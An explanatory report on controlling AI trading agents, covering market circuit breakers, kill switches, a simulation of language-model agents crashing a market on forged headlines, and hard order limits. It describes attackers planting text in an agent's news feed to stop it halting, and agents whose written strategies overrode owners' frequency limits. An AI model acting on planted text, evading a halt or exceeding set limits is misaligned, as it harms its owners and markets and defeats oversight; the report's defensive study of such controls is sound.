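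It was the tenth halt of the year. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reported the fifth, on 26 June, and a July report with the same title covered the eighth, on 29 July. The KOSPI fell sharply again on 23 November. It was down 5.1% by late morning, and the exchange restricted trading for the second session in a row but did not halt the whole market.

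Repeated halts did not prevent later falls, but they were not meant to. With ten halts in a year, researchers could test whether halts left buyers and sellers better prepared by comparing days when the index fell just far enough to trigger a halt, at 8%, with days when it fell by 7.5% and trading continued. The news on those days would be similar, so this would be a better test than comparing Korea with another country.

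### Halts aimed at AI agents

These halts all apply to all traders, but central banks are now considering whether trading by AI agents needs its own control. In *Agents of change*, a speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra on 30 June, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research. She was concerned that agents could amplify volatility if they respond alike to the same trigger, especially if their objectives drift from the original goals.

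Breeden wants Project Logos to identify which features of an agent's design cause herding. The work could also examine whether markets are resilient enough and whether agents could have public policy goals built into their objectives. She also suggested researching whether regulators need a market-wide control, such as a circuit breaker or kill switch, to restrict or halt trading if faulty AI models caused a crash, but she did not propose a rule. The Bank of England had already cited its simulations in an April letter rejecting a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). By September its governor, Andrew Bailey, was calling for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation, according to Popowicz (*Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, 2026).

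Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). A year later he sounded more worried, warning that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of offers to buy and sell (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The threat to supply matters for any halt because it implies that other traders depend on the agents' offers.

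The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, says recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and "multi-agent dynamics". Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's committee thinks agents have had limited use so far in the most important financial functions, and wants safeguards to develop as agents gain authority. In an October survey of financial firms, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy and 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

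Business Quarter also reports that agents could strain markets even when each one works as intended. A halt triggered only by a faulty model might not activate in that case. When 400 agents sell on the same forged headline, each may be following its instructions correctly, so the trigger would have to depend on their combined trading.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes triggers of this kind for a separate market in which AI agents trade services with one another. Software would monitor volatility, sudden increases in transactions between agents and attempts by one group to take over a resource. The first response would be mild and local, such as higher transaction costs or a limit on how often particular agents can act. If that failed, the operator could pause all non-essential agent activity. Trading would resume after an investigation had classified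 the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

Starting with a small intervention makes sense because a false alarm then does little harm. But the proposal gives no thresholds, and its design depends on a market that the operator controls from the start. On a stock exchange, people, conventional algorithms and AI agents all trade in the same order book. An investigation of unknown length would also trap sellers for much longer than the 15 minutes of a US halt.

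### Knowing which orders come from agents

An exchange that receives an order from a broker cannot see how the customer decided to place it. EU law requires trading venues to be able to identify orders generated by algorithms, using labels that their members supply, but the labels do not distinguish a language model from a simple moving-average rule. Robinhood and other brokers that run their own agent servers know which orders arrive through those servers and could pass that information to the exchange.

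Other cases would be harder to label. A trading firm may use a language model's forecast as one of several inputs to a conventional algorithm. A customer may let an agent operate the broker's ordinary website, or may type in the orders that an agent recommends. If a halt applied only to labelled orders, people would have good reason to avoid the label. Those who kept it might rush to sell before the halt, creating a magnet effect among the agents.

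Korea's "sidecar" rule halts only one class of orders. If KOSPI 200 futures fall by at least 5% and stay down for a minute, program trading stops for five minutes while other trading continues. This was the restriction of 23 November, described in The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). The sidecar had also triggered on 5 November, as The Korea Herald's *KRX activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reports, but the whole market still had to stop the next morning. Overnight news from the United States could explain that second fall, so the market-wide halt does not prove that the sidecar failed.

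The New York Stock Exchange once restricted program trades, which it defined by the size of the basket of stocks, when the market moved sharply. It dropped the restriction in 2007 because the rule had not reduced volatility. A definition based on baskets is easy to check, but it would miss several hundred agents that each sell one stock.

To solve the labelling problem, Tomašev and colleagues propose registering each agent under a cryptographic identity, linked to a verified legal owner, before it can enter the market. The closest equivalent on a stock exchange would be to make brokers register the agents that connect to them and to penalise false labels. This would not catch customers who type in an agent's advice, but they are slower and less likely to act all at once. The records would also be useful even when trading is not halted because, according to Business Quarter, firms need to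 know which system started a transaction, for whom and with what authority.

### Whether a halt would remove the buyers

Suppose traders want to sell 1,000 shares at the current price and buy 600, so 400 shares have no buyer. If agents want to sell 600 of those shares and buy 100, stopping them leaves 400 shares for sale and demand for 500, and the price can recover. If agents instead want to sell 300 and buy 400, stopping them leaves 700 shares for sale and demand for 200, so the shortfall in demand grows from 400 shares to 500.

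An agent-only halt therefore relieves selling pressure only when agents are selling more than they buy, and the exchange would have to work this out within seconds. In the experiments described earlier, language models often traded towards a share's underlying value, which suggests that they would buy in many panics, but they sell when they all believe the same false news.

Supporters of a halt can reply that much of the trading it removes may not be real demand, as when high-frequency traders passed contracts among themselves in the Flash Crash. An exchange could also block only the agents' sell orders and let them keep buying. This would keep buyers in the market, but after genuine bad news the agents' owners could not sell through them while everyone else sold.

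In a sudden crash, an ordinary circuit breaker has the advantage of working without labels or guesses about who is buying. An agent-only halt would be more useful during a slow slide. A Tier 1 stock that falls 1% a minute can lose a fifth of its value without triggering LULD. If the exchange could tell from labels that agents were doing most of the net selling, it could slow them down without stopping everyone else.

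## Halting an agent from inside the trading firm

A trading firm knows which orders its own agents sent, so it doesn't have the exchange's labelling problem and can stop one agent while everyone else keeps trading.

The need to stop trading software quickly predates language models. Wang and Saxena recount how, on 1 August 2012, the US firm Knight Capital accidentally reactivated old code on one of its servers. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, its software sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. Nothing outside the trading logic stopped the software. If the losses built up evenly, an automatic halt after five minutes would have avoided almost 90% of them.

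### What happens to orders and positions

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, requires a firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every venue, as an emergency measure. The firm must also be able to cancel only some of them, so it has to know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. According to ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), a firm can combine several switches and procedures instead of using a single button, as long as one decision is enough to withdraw every order or any subset at once.

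CQG's *Emergency Controls* describes a working tool for cancelling orders in commercial trading software. The operator selects orders by account, trader, contract or algorithm, can narrow the selection to purchases or sales, and then confirms the request, which guards against cancelling the wrong orders. An automatic halt has no operator to confirm the selection, so the firm has to decide in advance which orders it will cancel.

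A kill switch should close the order gate first, because cancelling orders achieves little if the agent keeps placing new ones. Suppose the agent from the first example has sold 300 of its 400 shares, and its offer for the last 100 is waiting at $9.95. The gate rejects any new orders from the agent, including those the model is still working out. The firm then asks the exchange to cancel the waiting order. A buyer may take the offer before the exchange cancels it, so the firm doesn't know what the account holds until the exchange reports a cancellation or a sale.

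Sometimes the firm's own connection fails. The European Commission requires trading venues to cancel a member's orders on request when the member is technically unable to do so. Venues must also be able to cancel erroneous duplicate orders, and to cancel orders after a suspension. CME Group's *MTF Venue Kill Functionality Policy* (2019), which covers its BrokerTec venues, provides for requests from customers and clearing houses as well as action by the venue or a regulator.

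Even after a successful cancellation, the agent's owner still has 100 shares. A kill switch leaves positions open. This is most dangerous for a short position, because its losses can keep growing while the agent that would have closed it is off. The switch may also stop an agent between paired trades, after it has bought shares but before it has sold the futures meant to offset them.

RTS 6 requires a policy for using the kill switch and a plan for managing the remaining orders and positions. The firm must also be able to shut an algorithm down without causing disorderly trading. But the firm can decide whether to hold or sell the positions.

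### Triggers and restarts

A person can operate the kill switch after an alert. The European Commission requires both the trader in charge and independent risk staff to monitor algorithmic trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of an event. Monitoring systems must also alert staff when an algorithm triggers an exchange's circuit breaker. Compliance staff need either direct access to the kill switch or constant contact with someone who has it. Staff must respond to alerts "as soon as possible", but there is no fixed deadline.

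RTS 6 also requires the firm to limit how many times a strategy can execute repeatedly. Once a strategy reaches the limit, the system shuts off automatically until a designated staff member turns it back on. This limit might have stopped Knight early. It is less useful against a language-model agent, which may need only one order to sell everything it holds. Better triggers for these agents are the size of the loss, a sudden fall in the price, or a change in behaviour, such as an agent that has always traded shares in large companies starting to buy thinly traded ones.

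ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) expects firms that rent an agent from an outside provider to be able to suspend or end its trading without the provider's consent or help. This is easy to arrange with a language model because the firm can close its own order gate even if the model keeps running on someone else's servers. The briefing also lists a change to the kill switch's logic among the reasons for a firm to consider retesting.

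Wang and Saxena recommend that before a firm restarts an agent, it save a copy of the agent's state and memory, then replay the day with clean data to find out which input misled the agent. The agent should resume with less borrowing and stricter checks before each trade. Its memory needs particular attention because an agent that has stored a false headline as a fact may act on it again the next morning.

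A halt after a sudden price move can reasonably end automatically after a few minutes, since the cause may have nothing to do with the agent. After a large loss, a person should decide whether the agent resumes trading. An agent should never be able to lift its own halt, because whatever led it to trade badly could also lead it to resume.

### Why the halt must not wait for the model

TradingAgents takes four minutes to make a decision, so it would often stop too late. But even a faster model should not control the halt, because its faulty judgement may be the reason a halt is needed. If it treats a forged headline as true, it will rate selling as the cautious choice. An attacker can also plant text in its news feed to steer it away from stopping. The model's provider may have an outage when the firm needs an answer.

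A fast path avoids these problems by using only numbers from the broker and the exchange. When the price drops sharply, volatility changes abruptly, or the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices jumps, the code blocks new orders and cancels pending ones the account doesn't need. Wang and Saxena found no such path in any of the 15 published designs they reviewed, so they built a simulated market to measure the harm from not having one.

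### How three models traded on bad news

They first measured how the language models GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash trade. They showed each model 108 market snapshots three times each, for a total of 324 decisions per model. Each snapshot gave the recent prices of one stock and the state of a 300-share position, and the model responded with an order to buy, sell or hold.

The 108 snapshots covered every combination of three stocks, nine price changes over the last five minutes (from −6% to +6%), two positions (new or already down 3%) and two news conditions. Half the snapshots included an unsourced report that US regulators were investigating the company's accounts, and the rest included no news.

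With the report, DeepSeek and Gemini sold in every case and Luna sold in 77%, almost always the whole position. Without the report, Luna never traded, while DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had just fallen 6% and its position was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if its position was new, but sometimes sold if the position was losing money.

The wording of the headline and the prompt made little difference, so a risk manager in the prompt is evidently no substitute for risk controls in the code. In a second test, DeepSeek and Luna read about a lowered profit forecast or a chief executive's resignation instead. The team also tried a prompt in which analysts summarised the market and a risk manager urged caution, as in designs like TradingAgents. DeepSeek sold in at least 25 of 27 cases for each combination of headline and prompt, and Luna in at least 20. Without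 a headline, the cautious prompt led to sales in only 4 or 5 of 27 cases.

The team then replayed four hoaxes that had moved real share prices. These are the shares of decisions to sell, with the invented report for comparison:

| Item | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented report of an investigation | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Emulex press release, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
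| Associated Press tweet, 2013 (Obama's name removed) | under 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Report of an explosion at the Pentagon, 2023 | under 4% | 99% | 90% |
| Tweet from a fake Eli Lilly account, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |

Luna usually held its shares after the two explosion stories, writing that the news needed confirmation. It did not show the same caution with the Emulex release, which looked like an ordinary company announcement and came through a press-release service. An attacker who knows this would forge a routine announcement rather than a dramatic story.

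### The simulated market

The market has one stock, worth a constant $100, and runs for an hour in steps of one second. The price rule is:

price change = λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + noise

The noise has a standard deviation of one cent. The market impact per share, λ, starts at $0.0004, so selling 300 shares lowers the price by 12 cents. λ can rise to five times its starting value when prices have been volatile over the last minute, which imitates the way offers to buy disappeared in the 2010 Flash Crash.

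Value traders pull the price back. They buy 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price is below $100, and sell when it is above. If others sell steadily at s shares a second, the price stops falling when the value traders are buying just as many:

80 × (100 − P) = s

The price P therefore settles s/80 dollars below $100. The speed of the selling matters as much as its size, because selling the same number of shares in less time pushes the price down further.

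Each simulated agent manages 300 shares and makes a decision every 240 seconds, the delay measured for TradingAgents. The agents start their cycles at different times. They buy and sell at the rates measured for one of the three models, and an agent that sells does so by placing its whole position in one order. The team ran 50 simulations of each setting and counted a price drop to at least 5% below the stock's value as a flash crash.

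Three shocks start at minute ten:

| Shock | What happens | Fall without agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fake headline | The invented report reaches about 93% of agents | 0.1% |
| Sell program | Someone sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes | 2.6% |
| Outside crash | Someone sells 220,000 shares over five minutes | 9.2% |

The formula reproduces the last two almost exactly. It gives a fall of $2.50 for the sell program, at 200 shares a second, and $9.17 for the outside crash, at about 733 shares a second.

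It also shows why agents are dangerous here. Together, the 400 agents hold 120,000 shares, the same number as in the sell program. If nearly all the agents sell within one four-minute cycle, they sell close to 500 shares a second, and the price should fall by about $6. The simulated fall was larger, at 9.6%, because the orders arrive in blocks of 300 shares and each share moves the price more once the market becomes volatile.

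### Crashes with and without an attacker

After the fake headline, all runs with 400 agents crashed, whichever model the agents followed. The crash rate rose abruptly with the number of DeepSeek agents, from 2% of runs with 100 agents to 30% with 150 and 92% with 200. An attacker could profit by selling the stock short before publishing the headline, without breaking into any agent's software. The agents' owners ended up 5.2% worse off with 400 agents, and 10.5% worse off with 800, than if they had held their shares.

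DeepSeek agents also made trouble when there was no attacker, because they sell when prices fall:

| DeepSeek agents | Headline runs that crashed | Depth of the outside crash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 9.2% |
| 200 | 92% | 13.8% |
| 400 | 100% | 17.3% |
| 800 | 100% | 23.7% |

With 400 agents, the outside crash was nearly twice as deep, and the agents sold about two thirds of their owners' shares for at least 5% less than the shares were worth. The smaller sell program, which the market could absorb without agents, caused a flash crash in 94% of runs with 300 DeepSeek agents. Gemini agents' purchases softened the falls, so it took 800 of them to produce a similar rate. Luna agents had no effect on either price shock.

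The headline result is more reliable than the price shocks because it depends on sales that happened in most or all of the measured decisions. The price shocks depend on rarer choices, each estimated from nine answers per market state. When the team redrew those answers at random, 400 DeepSeek agents still deepened the outside crash to between about 16% and 18%. But with 800 Gemini agents, the share of sell-program runs that crashed ranged from none to all, so that estimate is very unreliable.

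Wang and Saxena also replaced the measured rates with live calls to Luna during the ten minutes after the headline, so the model received prices that its own agents had already moved. With 200 agents, 9 of 10 runs crashed, and with 400 agents all 5 did, just as with the measured rates.

### What each control changed

The team then tested three controls:

- The fast path freezes all the agents' new orders for ten minutes if the price falls unusually far within a minute. The threshold is three times the standard deviation of one-minute price changes in a calm market.
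- The loss halt stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position, or about $900. It comes with a cap of 300 shares per agent.
- News corroboration lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it.

These are the average deepest falls with 400 DeepSeek agents:

| Controls | Fake headline | Sell program | Outside crash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
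| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Fast path | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Loss halt and cap | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| News corroboration | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Fast path, loss halt and cap | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The fast path had the largest effect on its own. One agent's sale lowers the price by 12 cents. A minute of noise has a standard deviation of at most about 8 cents (0.01 × √60), so the threshold is at most about 23 cents. Two sales close together are therefore enough to trigger the fast path, which stops the hundreds of orders that would have followed.

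The loss halt reacts later to a headline, because the agents start selling before any of them has lost money. It begins to help once the price is down by about 3%, and 6% of runs still crash. It works better in the outside crash, where the agents lose money before they start to sell.

Corroboration stopped the agents from reacting to the fake headline but did not prevent selling in response to prices. It can also fail if a second outlet copies the first. When the check failed for half of 400 agents, 88% of runs crashed, but none did when the fast path and loss halt were also running. A check on the source's name would probably have passed all four historical hoaxes, because they came through a hacked news account, accounts that looked verified and a real press-release service.

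The simulation favors the fast path because its value traders are not agents, so they keep buying while the agents are frozen. In a real panic, some of those buyers might be agents and therefore frozen too. An exchange's agent-only halt would face the same difficulty.

An attacker could also trigger the freeze on purpose. At the simulated market's starting depth, a quick sale of 600 shares would usually be enough. A freeze is much less harmful than a crash, but it could stop the agents from trading at a time that suits the attacker. Wang and Saxena suggest that a fast path should not react to every brief spike, which would make this attack more expensive.

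### Stopping compared with selling

Many investors already use a different loss limit, the stop-loss order, which sells the position when the price falls to a set level. The loss halt stops further trading but keeps the position. When the team replaced the halt with a stop-loss at the same 3% threshold, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs.

A stop-loss is a sensible way for one investor in a busy market to limit a loss, but when hundreds of agents use them in one stock, each sale can trigger the next. Suppose 400 agents have trigger prices spread evenly over $4, one for every cent. The first agent sells 300 shares and lowers the price by 12 cents, which triggers about 12 more agents. Their sales lower the price by another $1.44 and trigger over 100 more, and within seconds all 400 have sold.

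The value traders cannot buy fast enough to interrupt this. Even when the price is $10 too low, they buy only 800 shares a second. If all 120,000 shares reach the market at once, the price rule gives a fall of $48 before accounting for the rise in λ caused by the market's volatility.

The fast path didn't help, because it freezes the agents' decisions and the stop-loss sales bypassed it. In the outside crash, the price collapsed in all 150 runs even with the fast path on. A firm that uses both rules should make sure neither can send orders the other would block.

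The loss halt breaks the chain because an agent that stops trading adds no sales. Its owner keeps the shares and so benefits when the price recovers.

Halting might not help if the price never recovers, so Wang and Saxena tested a case in which the stock's true value fell by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their owners ended up 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had held. With the fast path and loss halt, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value. The owners still lost the 8%, but they avoided selling at the lowest prices.

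That answers the objection for a single piece of bad news within an hour, but not for a company that keeps getting worse for weeks, a short position or shares bought with borrowed money. In those cases somebody eventually has to close the position, and based on the simulation, it may be safer to do so gradually. When each agent split its sale into four equal orders over one cycle, none of the headline runs with 200 agents crashed, compared with about 90% when each agent sold in one order. With 400 agents, all runs crashed either way.

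### Why the exchange's pause did not start

Wang and Saxena also added Limit Up-Limit Down with a 5% band to the market. It triggered no pauses in the 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents, or in 1,500 runs with the replayed hoaxes. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price still fell by 8.2%.

The agents' orders arrive over four minutes, so the five-minute average falls along with the price. A steady fall of 8.2% over that time is about 2% a minute, which is right at the limit of what a 5% band can detect. To start a pause, the price must also stay at the band for 15 seconds.

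On a real exchange, the reference price lags a little more, so some of these falls might have triggered a pause. But most thinly traded stocks have a 10% band, so a fall of this size would usually not trigger one.

The rule had more effect in the outside crash. Trading paused twice per run, and with 400 DeepSeek agents the price fell by 12.9% instead of 17.3%. The fast path and loss halt reduced the fall to 9.2%. An exchange's pause is therefore a useful backup, but a firm should not rely on it to stop its own agents.

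### False halts in calm markets

The fast path's low threshold has a cost when nothing is wrong, because ordinary trades by a few agents can move the price far enough to trigger it. These are the average numbers of halts in a calm hour with 400 agents:

| Model | Threshold of three standard deviations | Threshold of five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Luna | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Gemini | 2.4 | 1.5 |

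Each halt lasts ten minutes, so at the lower threshold Gemini agents would be halted for about 24 minutes of every calm hour. With the fast path, loss halt and cap all running, their trading fell from 9.8% of their holdings per hour to 4.1%. The 300-share cap contributed because the agents started with 300 shares and could not buy more. With a cap of 600, their trading returned to 9.8%.

The higher threshold gives up a little protection. At five standard deviations, the fast path and loss halt kept every shock within 1.5 percentage points of its depth without agents. For an agent that trades as often as Gemini, the higher threshold is probably better. A firm can find its own threshold by counting how often the rule would have triggered during a few months of ordinary trading.

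### Clocks, variety and market depth

In the main simulation, the agents start at different moments but all take four minutes per decision. Real agents run at different speeds. When each agent had its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, the sales spread out, and the headline caused a crash in only 13% of runs with 400 agents, down from 100%. With 600 agents, 97% of runs still crashed. A broker could get some of this benefit by adding a random delay to agents' orders, but the delay would not prevent crashes if there were enough agents.

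Speeding up 400 DeepSeek agents to one decision a minute deepened the outside crash to 35.9%, because the agents sold sooner and the value traders had less time to buy. Developers who shorten the debate inside a trading agent may therefore make a large group of them more dangerous, unless they also add a halt outside the model.

Making the agents less alike helped only when there were fewer of them. With five investor personalities, such as a retiree or a day trader, 200 DeepSeek agents crashed the market in 4% of headline runs, but 400 still crashed it in every run. Luna agents with the momentum trader personality sold into falling prices, and the sell program, which had never caused a crash with ordinary Luna agents, now caused one in every run with 400 agents.

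In the main setting and all 14 variations, the fast path and loss halt kept price shocks within 1.1 percentage points of the depth they reached without agents. The evidence for the two controls is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular crash figure.

The figure of 400 agents applies only to a thinly traded stock. In a market five times deeper, it took about 1,500 agents to cause a crash in every headline run. That is about 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts in September 2026, though they would all have to hold the same stock and follow the same model. For a very large company, the number would be far higher. Wang and Saxena suggest estimating the number for a particular stock by fitting the ABIDES simulator to its order book.

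The market also has simplifications that adding more agents would not fix. Its value traders always know what the stock is worth and never run out of money, so every crash without stop-losses ends within minutes. It has only one stock, so selling cannot spread the way it spread between shares and funds on 24 August 2015. A real crash could last longer and affect more assets, and a halted agent might then have to hold its position for days.

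## Writing hard limits on orders

A hard limit checks each order before it leaves the firm, whereas a fast path or a loss halt acts only after prices or losses have moved. The check uses only the agent's proposed order and the current state of the account to accept the order, reject it, or shrink it to a size that passes. The model's reasoning is not an input, so a persuasive argument for a bad order doesn't affect the result.

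### The common limits as inequalities

Suppose an agent proposes to trade q shares at a limit price p. The gate also needs these figures:

- R is a reference price, such as the last trade.
- N is the number of shares the account holds. B and S are the numbers in its waiting buy and sell orders.
- H is the value of everything the account holds, and W is the value of its waiting buy orders.
- E is the account's total value now, and E₀ is its value at the start of the day.
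- k is the number of orders the agent has sent in the last minute.

| Limit | The order passes if | Example setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order size | q ≤ Q | Q = 300 shares |
| Price distance | R(1 − c) ≤ p ≤ R(1 + c) | c = 5% |
| Position, when buying | N + B + q ≤ M | M = 800 shares |
| Position, when selling | N − S − q ≥ 0 | No short sales |
| Total exposure, when buying | H + W + pq ≤ L × E | L = 90% |
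| Order rate | k + 1 ≤ K | K = 5 per minute |
| Daily loss, when buying | E ≥ (1 − D) × E₀ | D = 3% |
| Permitted instruments | The instrument is on a fixed list | Listed shares only |

Each limit catches mistakes that the others miss. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the release that introduced the US market access rule, gives the example of a trader who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but types 2 shares at $2,000. Two shares is a tiny order and the total is $4,000 either way, so limits on size and value would let it through, and only a limit on price would stop it.

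The order-rate limit protects against software that keeps sending orders by mistake. In another of the SEC's examples, a faulty algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million. With a limit of five orders a minute, it would send ten, worth $60,000.

The list of permitted instruments can matter more than any numerical limit, because it determines whether the possible loss is capped. An option gives its buyer the right to buy or sell shares at a set price, for a fee called the premium. The buyer can lose only the premium, but someone who sells an option to buy shares without owning those shares can lose an unlimited amount. Wang and Saxena describe an open-source agent that can open positions only by buying options, so it can lose no more than the premiums it has paid, and its code caps how much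 it spends.

A market order has no price to check, so the gate can turn it into a limit order at the worst price the gate would allow. For a sale in the small company's order book from the first example, that would be around $9.50. The order then trades at an acceptable price or waits.

### One account at the gate

An account started the day worth $10,100. It now holds 400 shares worth $10 each and $6,000 in cash, for a total of $10,000. A few seconds ago, the agent placed an order to buy 250 shares at $9.95, and that order is still open. The agent now proposes to buy another 200 shares at $10.

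| Test | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order size | 200 ≤ 300 | Pass |
| Price distance | $9.50 ≤ $10.00 ≤ $10.50 | Pass |
| Position, ignoring the waiting order | 400 + 200 = 600 ≤ 800 | Pass |
| Position, counting the waiting order | 400 + 250 + 200 = 850 > 800 | Fail |
| Total exposure | $4,000 + $2,487.50 + $2,000 = $8,487.50 ≤ $9,000 | Pass |
| Order rate | 1 + 1 = 2 ≤ 5 | Pass |
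| Daily loss | $10,000 ≥ $9,797 | Pass |
| Permitted instruments | Listed share | Pass |

The order and the resulting 600 shares would both be within the limit. But the exchange will fill the waiting order as soon as a seller accepts $9.95, without another check by the gate. The gate therefore has to count every waiting order as if it had already traded.

The same applies to sales. If the agent has an order waiting to sell 300 of its 400 shares and proposes to sell 200 more, it owns enough shares for either order but not for both. If both trade, the account is short 100 shares, and its possible loss has no upper bound. The gate also can't count waiting sales as offsetting purchases, because the purchases might trade first.

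Counting this way guarantees that the position never exceeds M, however fast the market moves. When a waiting purchase trades, its shares move from B to N, so N + B stays the same. A cancellation or a sale lowers the sum. Only a new purchase order can raise it, and the gate checks every one.

The limits on exposure and loss are weaker because price changes can breach them without any order. An account with $9,000 of shares and $1,000 in cash is exactly at the 90% limit. If the shares rise by 20%, they make up 91.5% of its value. The daily-loss limit stops further purchases after a 3% fall, but the shares already in the account can keep falling.

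The SEC wants brokers to count orders when they enter the market, because waiting for trades to complete would be too slow. But it allows them to discount waiting orders that will probably never trade, if a reasonable model supports the discount. Counting the 250-share order at 40% would add only 100 shares to the sum, and the new order would pass at 700. A discount based on calm markets is least accurate in a crash, because a sharp fall in price reaches all the waiting buy orders, including those that seldom trade on a normal day.

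A firm with several gates has to divide the limit among them. The SEC describes a customer with a $1,000,000 credit limit and access to five exchanges. The broker may set a limit of $200,000 at each, but if the customer uses less at one exchange, the broker can't raise the limit at another. A firm also has to divide the limit among several agents trading from one account, unless they all send their orders through a single gate.

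### Reject, shrink or restrict the choices

The gate can deal with the 200-share order in three ways:

| Method | What happens | What it assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rejection | No order goes out | Doing nothing is safe |
| Projection | The gate buys 150 shares instead | A smaller trade still serves its purpose |
| Restricting the choices | The agent learns beforehand that it can buy at most 150 | The account has not changed since |

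Rejecting the order is the simplest response, and the agent can read the reason and try again. This works well for purchases, since an agent that buys nothing takes on no new risk, but it can be dangerous when the agent is trying to close a position. *AllPath* (2026) describes a deployed trading agent whose gate limits the value of each order, the number of trades per day and the total exposure to options, but never lets the value limits stop the agent from closing an option position. The gate still has to confirm that such an order closes the position. If an account holds 400 shares and already has an open order to sell 300, an order to sell 200 more could leave it 100 shares short.

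Projection replaces the order with the nearest one that passes every test. For a purchase, the permitted size is the smallest of four numbers:

q′ = min(q, Q, M − N − B, (L × E − H − W) / p)

In the example, these are 200, 300, 150 and 251, so the gate buys 150 shares. This keeps most of the trade, but the smaller order may not serve the trade's purpose. If the agent was buying 200 shares and selling futures to offset the risk, shrinking only the purchase leaves it with too many futures sold. The software also has to tell the agent how many shares were bought, or the agent will base its next decision on the wrong number of shares.

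A projected order often lands exactly on the limit. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns that small numerical errors can make a projected action unsafe, and suggests research into projecting to a point some distance inside the boundary. A trading firm could get a similar margin by setting the gate's limit at 760 shares when the true maximum is 800.

The third method comes from safe reinforcement learning, where researchers use the term "shield" for code that keeps an agent's actions within safe bounds. The version that removes unsafe choices in advance is also called action masking. If an agent picks from a fixed set of actions, the software sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero and rescales the rest. For a language model, the software can offer an order tool that accepts at most 150 shares. Zhang and colleagues applied the idea more broadly in Prediction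 Arena, where agents could use only approved tools for trading, web search and notes, and the software rejected any other call.

Limiting the agent to a list of allowed orders avoids wasted decisions, but the list can go out of date. If TradingAgents received the list at 10:00 and returned an order at 10:04, the waiting order could have traded in between, or another agent could have used up what remained of the limit. The gate therefore needs to check the order again when it arrives.

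In one options-trading agent from Wang and Saxena's audit, code constructs a complete trade and runs it through ten checks before calling the language model, which can only veto the trade. A deceived model could therefore make the agent miss a good trade but not place a forbidden one.

In the survey's benchmarks, replacing an unsafe action with a safe one worked better than projection or masking. The benchmarks tested agents that were still learning, on control tasks rather than trading. For a language model that has finished training, the choice of method probably depends more on the type of order. Rejection suits paired trades, projection suits single purchases, and masking suits agents that would otherwise keep proposing orders that fail.

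All three depend on correct data about the account. Suppose the 250-share order trades, and the broker's data feed removes it from the list of waiting orders a moment before adding the shares to the holdings. During that moment the gate counts 400 shares and no waiting orders, so it accepts the 200-share purchase. Adding the shares first would avoid this, because the gate would briefly count them twice and could only be too strict. If the data are missing or out of date, the gate should reject new purchases.

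### Why an instruction in a prompt is not a hard limit

Writing "never hold more than 800 shares" in a prompt makes a larger position less likely but doesn't prevent it. If a model breaks the instruction once in 1,000 decisions and decides every five minutes, it makes 78 decisions in a trading day of six and a half hours and breaks the rule about once every 13 trading days. An attacker who plants text in the model's news feed could raise that rate. Planted text can't change the gate's result, which depends only on the order and the account.

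The largest body of evidence on this comes from two groups of agents that traded cryptocurrencies in 2026, described in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026). The first group was 3,505 accounts that traded real money for 21 days. The second was a later system of 500 to 599 agents, most of which made simulated trades. In both, owners set sliders for features such as trading frequency and described a strategy in their own words. In the first system, the sliders kept trading within bounds even when the written strategy called for more. In the second, the written strategy routinely overrode the frequency slider, though an owner who moved it to its lowest setting would probably have thought of it as a limit.

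Barton and colleagues also tried to make the agents in the second system more careful by having them work out how far the price could move against them before the exchange closed their position. Agents stated this distance in 45% of the turns when they opened a position, but they chose the same position sizes as before. The exchange later closed 5.8% of the positions for which they had stated it and 1.2% of the others. Stating the distance evidently did not prevent these closures, though it probably did not cause them either, since agents with aggressive plans may have been more likely to mention it.

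A rule in code seems to help more than an instruction to the agent, a principle Barton and colleagues call "mechanism over exhortation". They estimate that attaching a fixed stop-loss and profit target to each position when it opened would have improved the average result per position by 0.39%, mostly by preventing the worst losses. The agents still would not have been profitable. Barton and colleagues build and run these systems, so they have some interest in finding that the surrounding software matters most.

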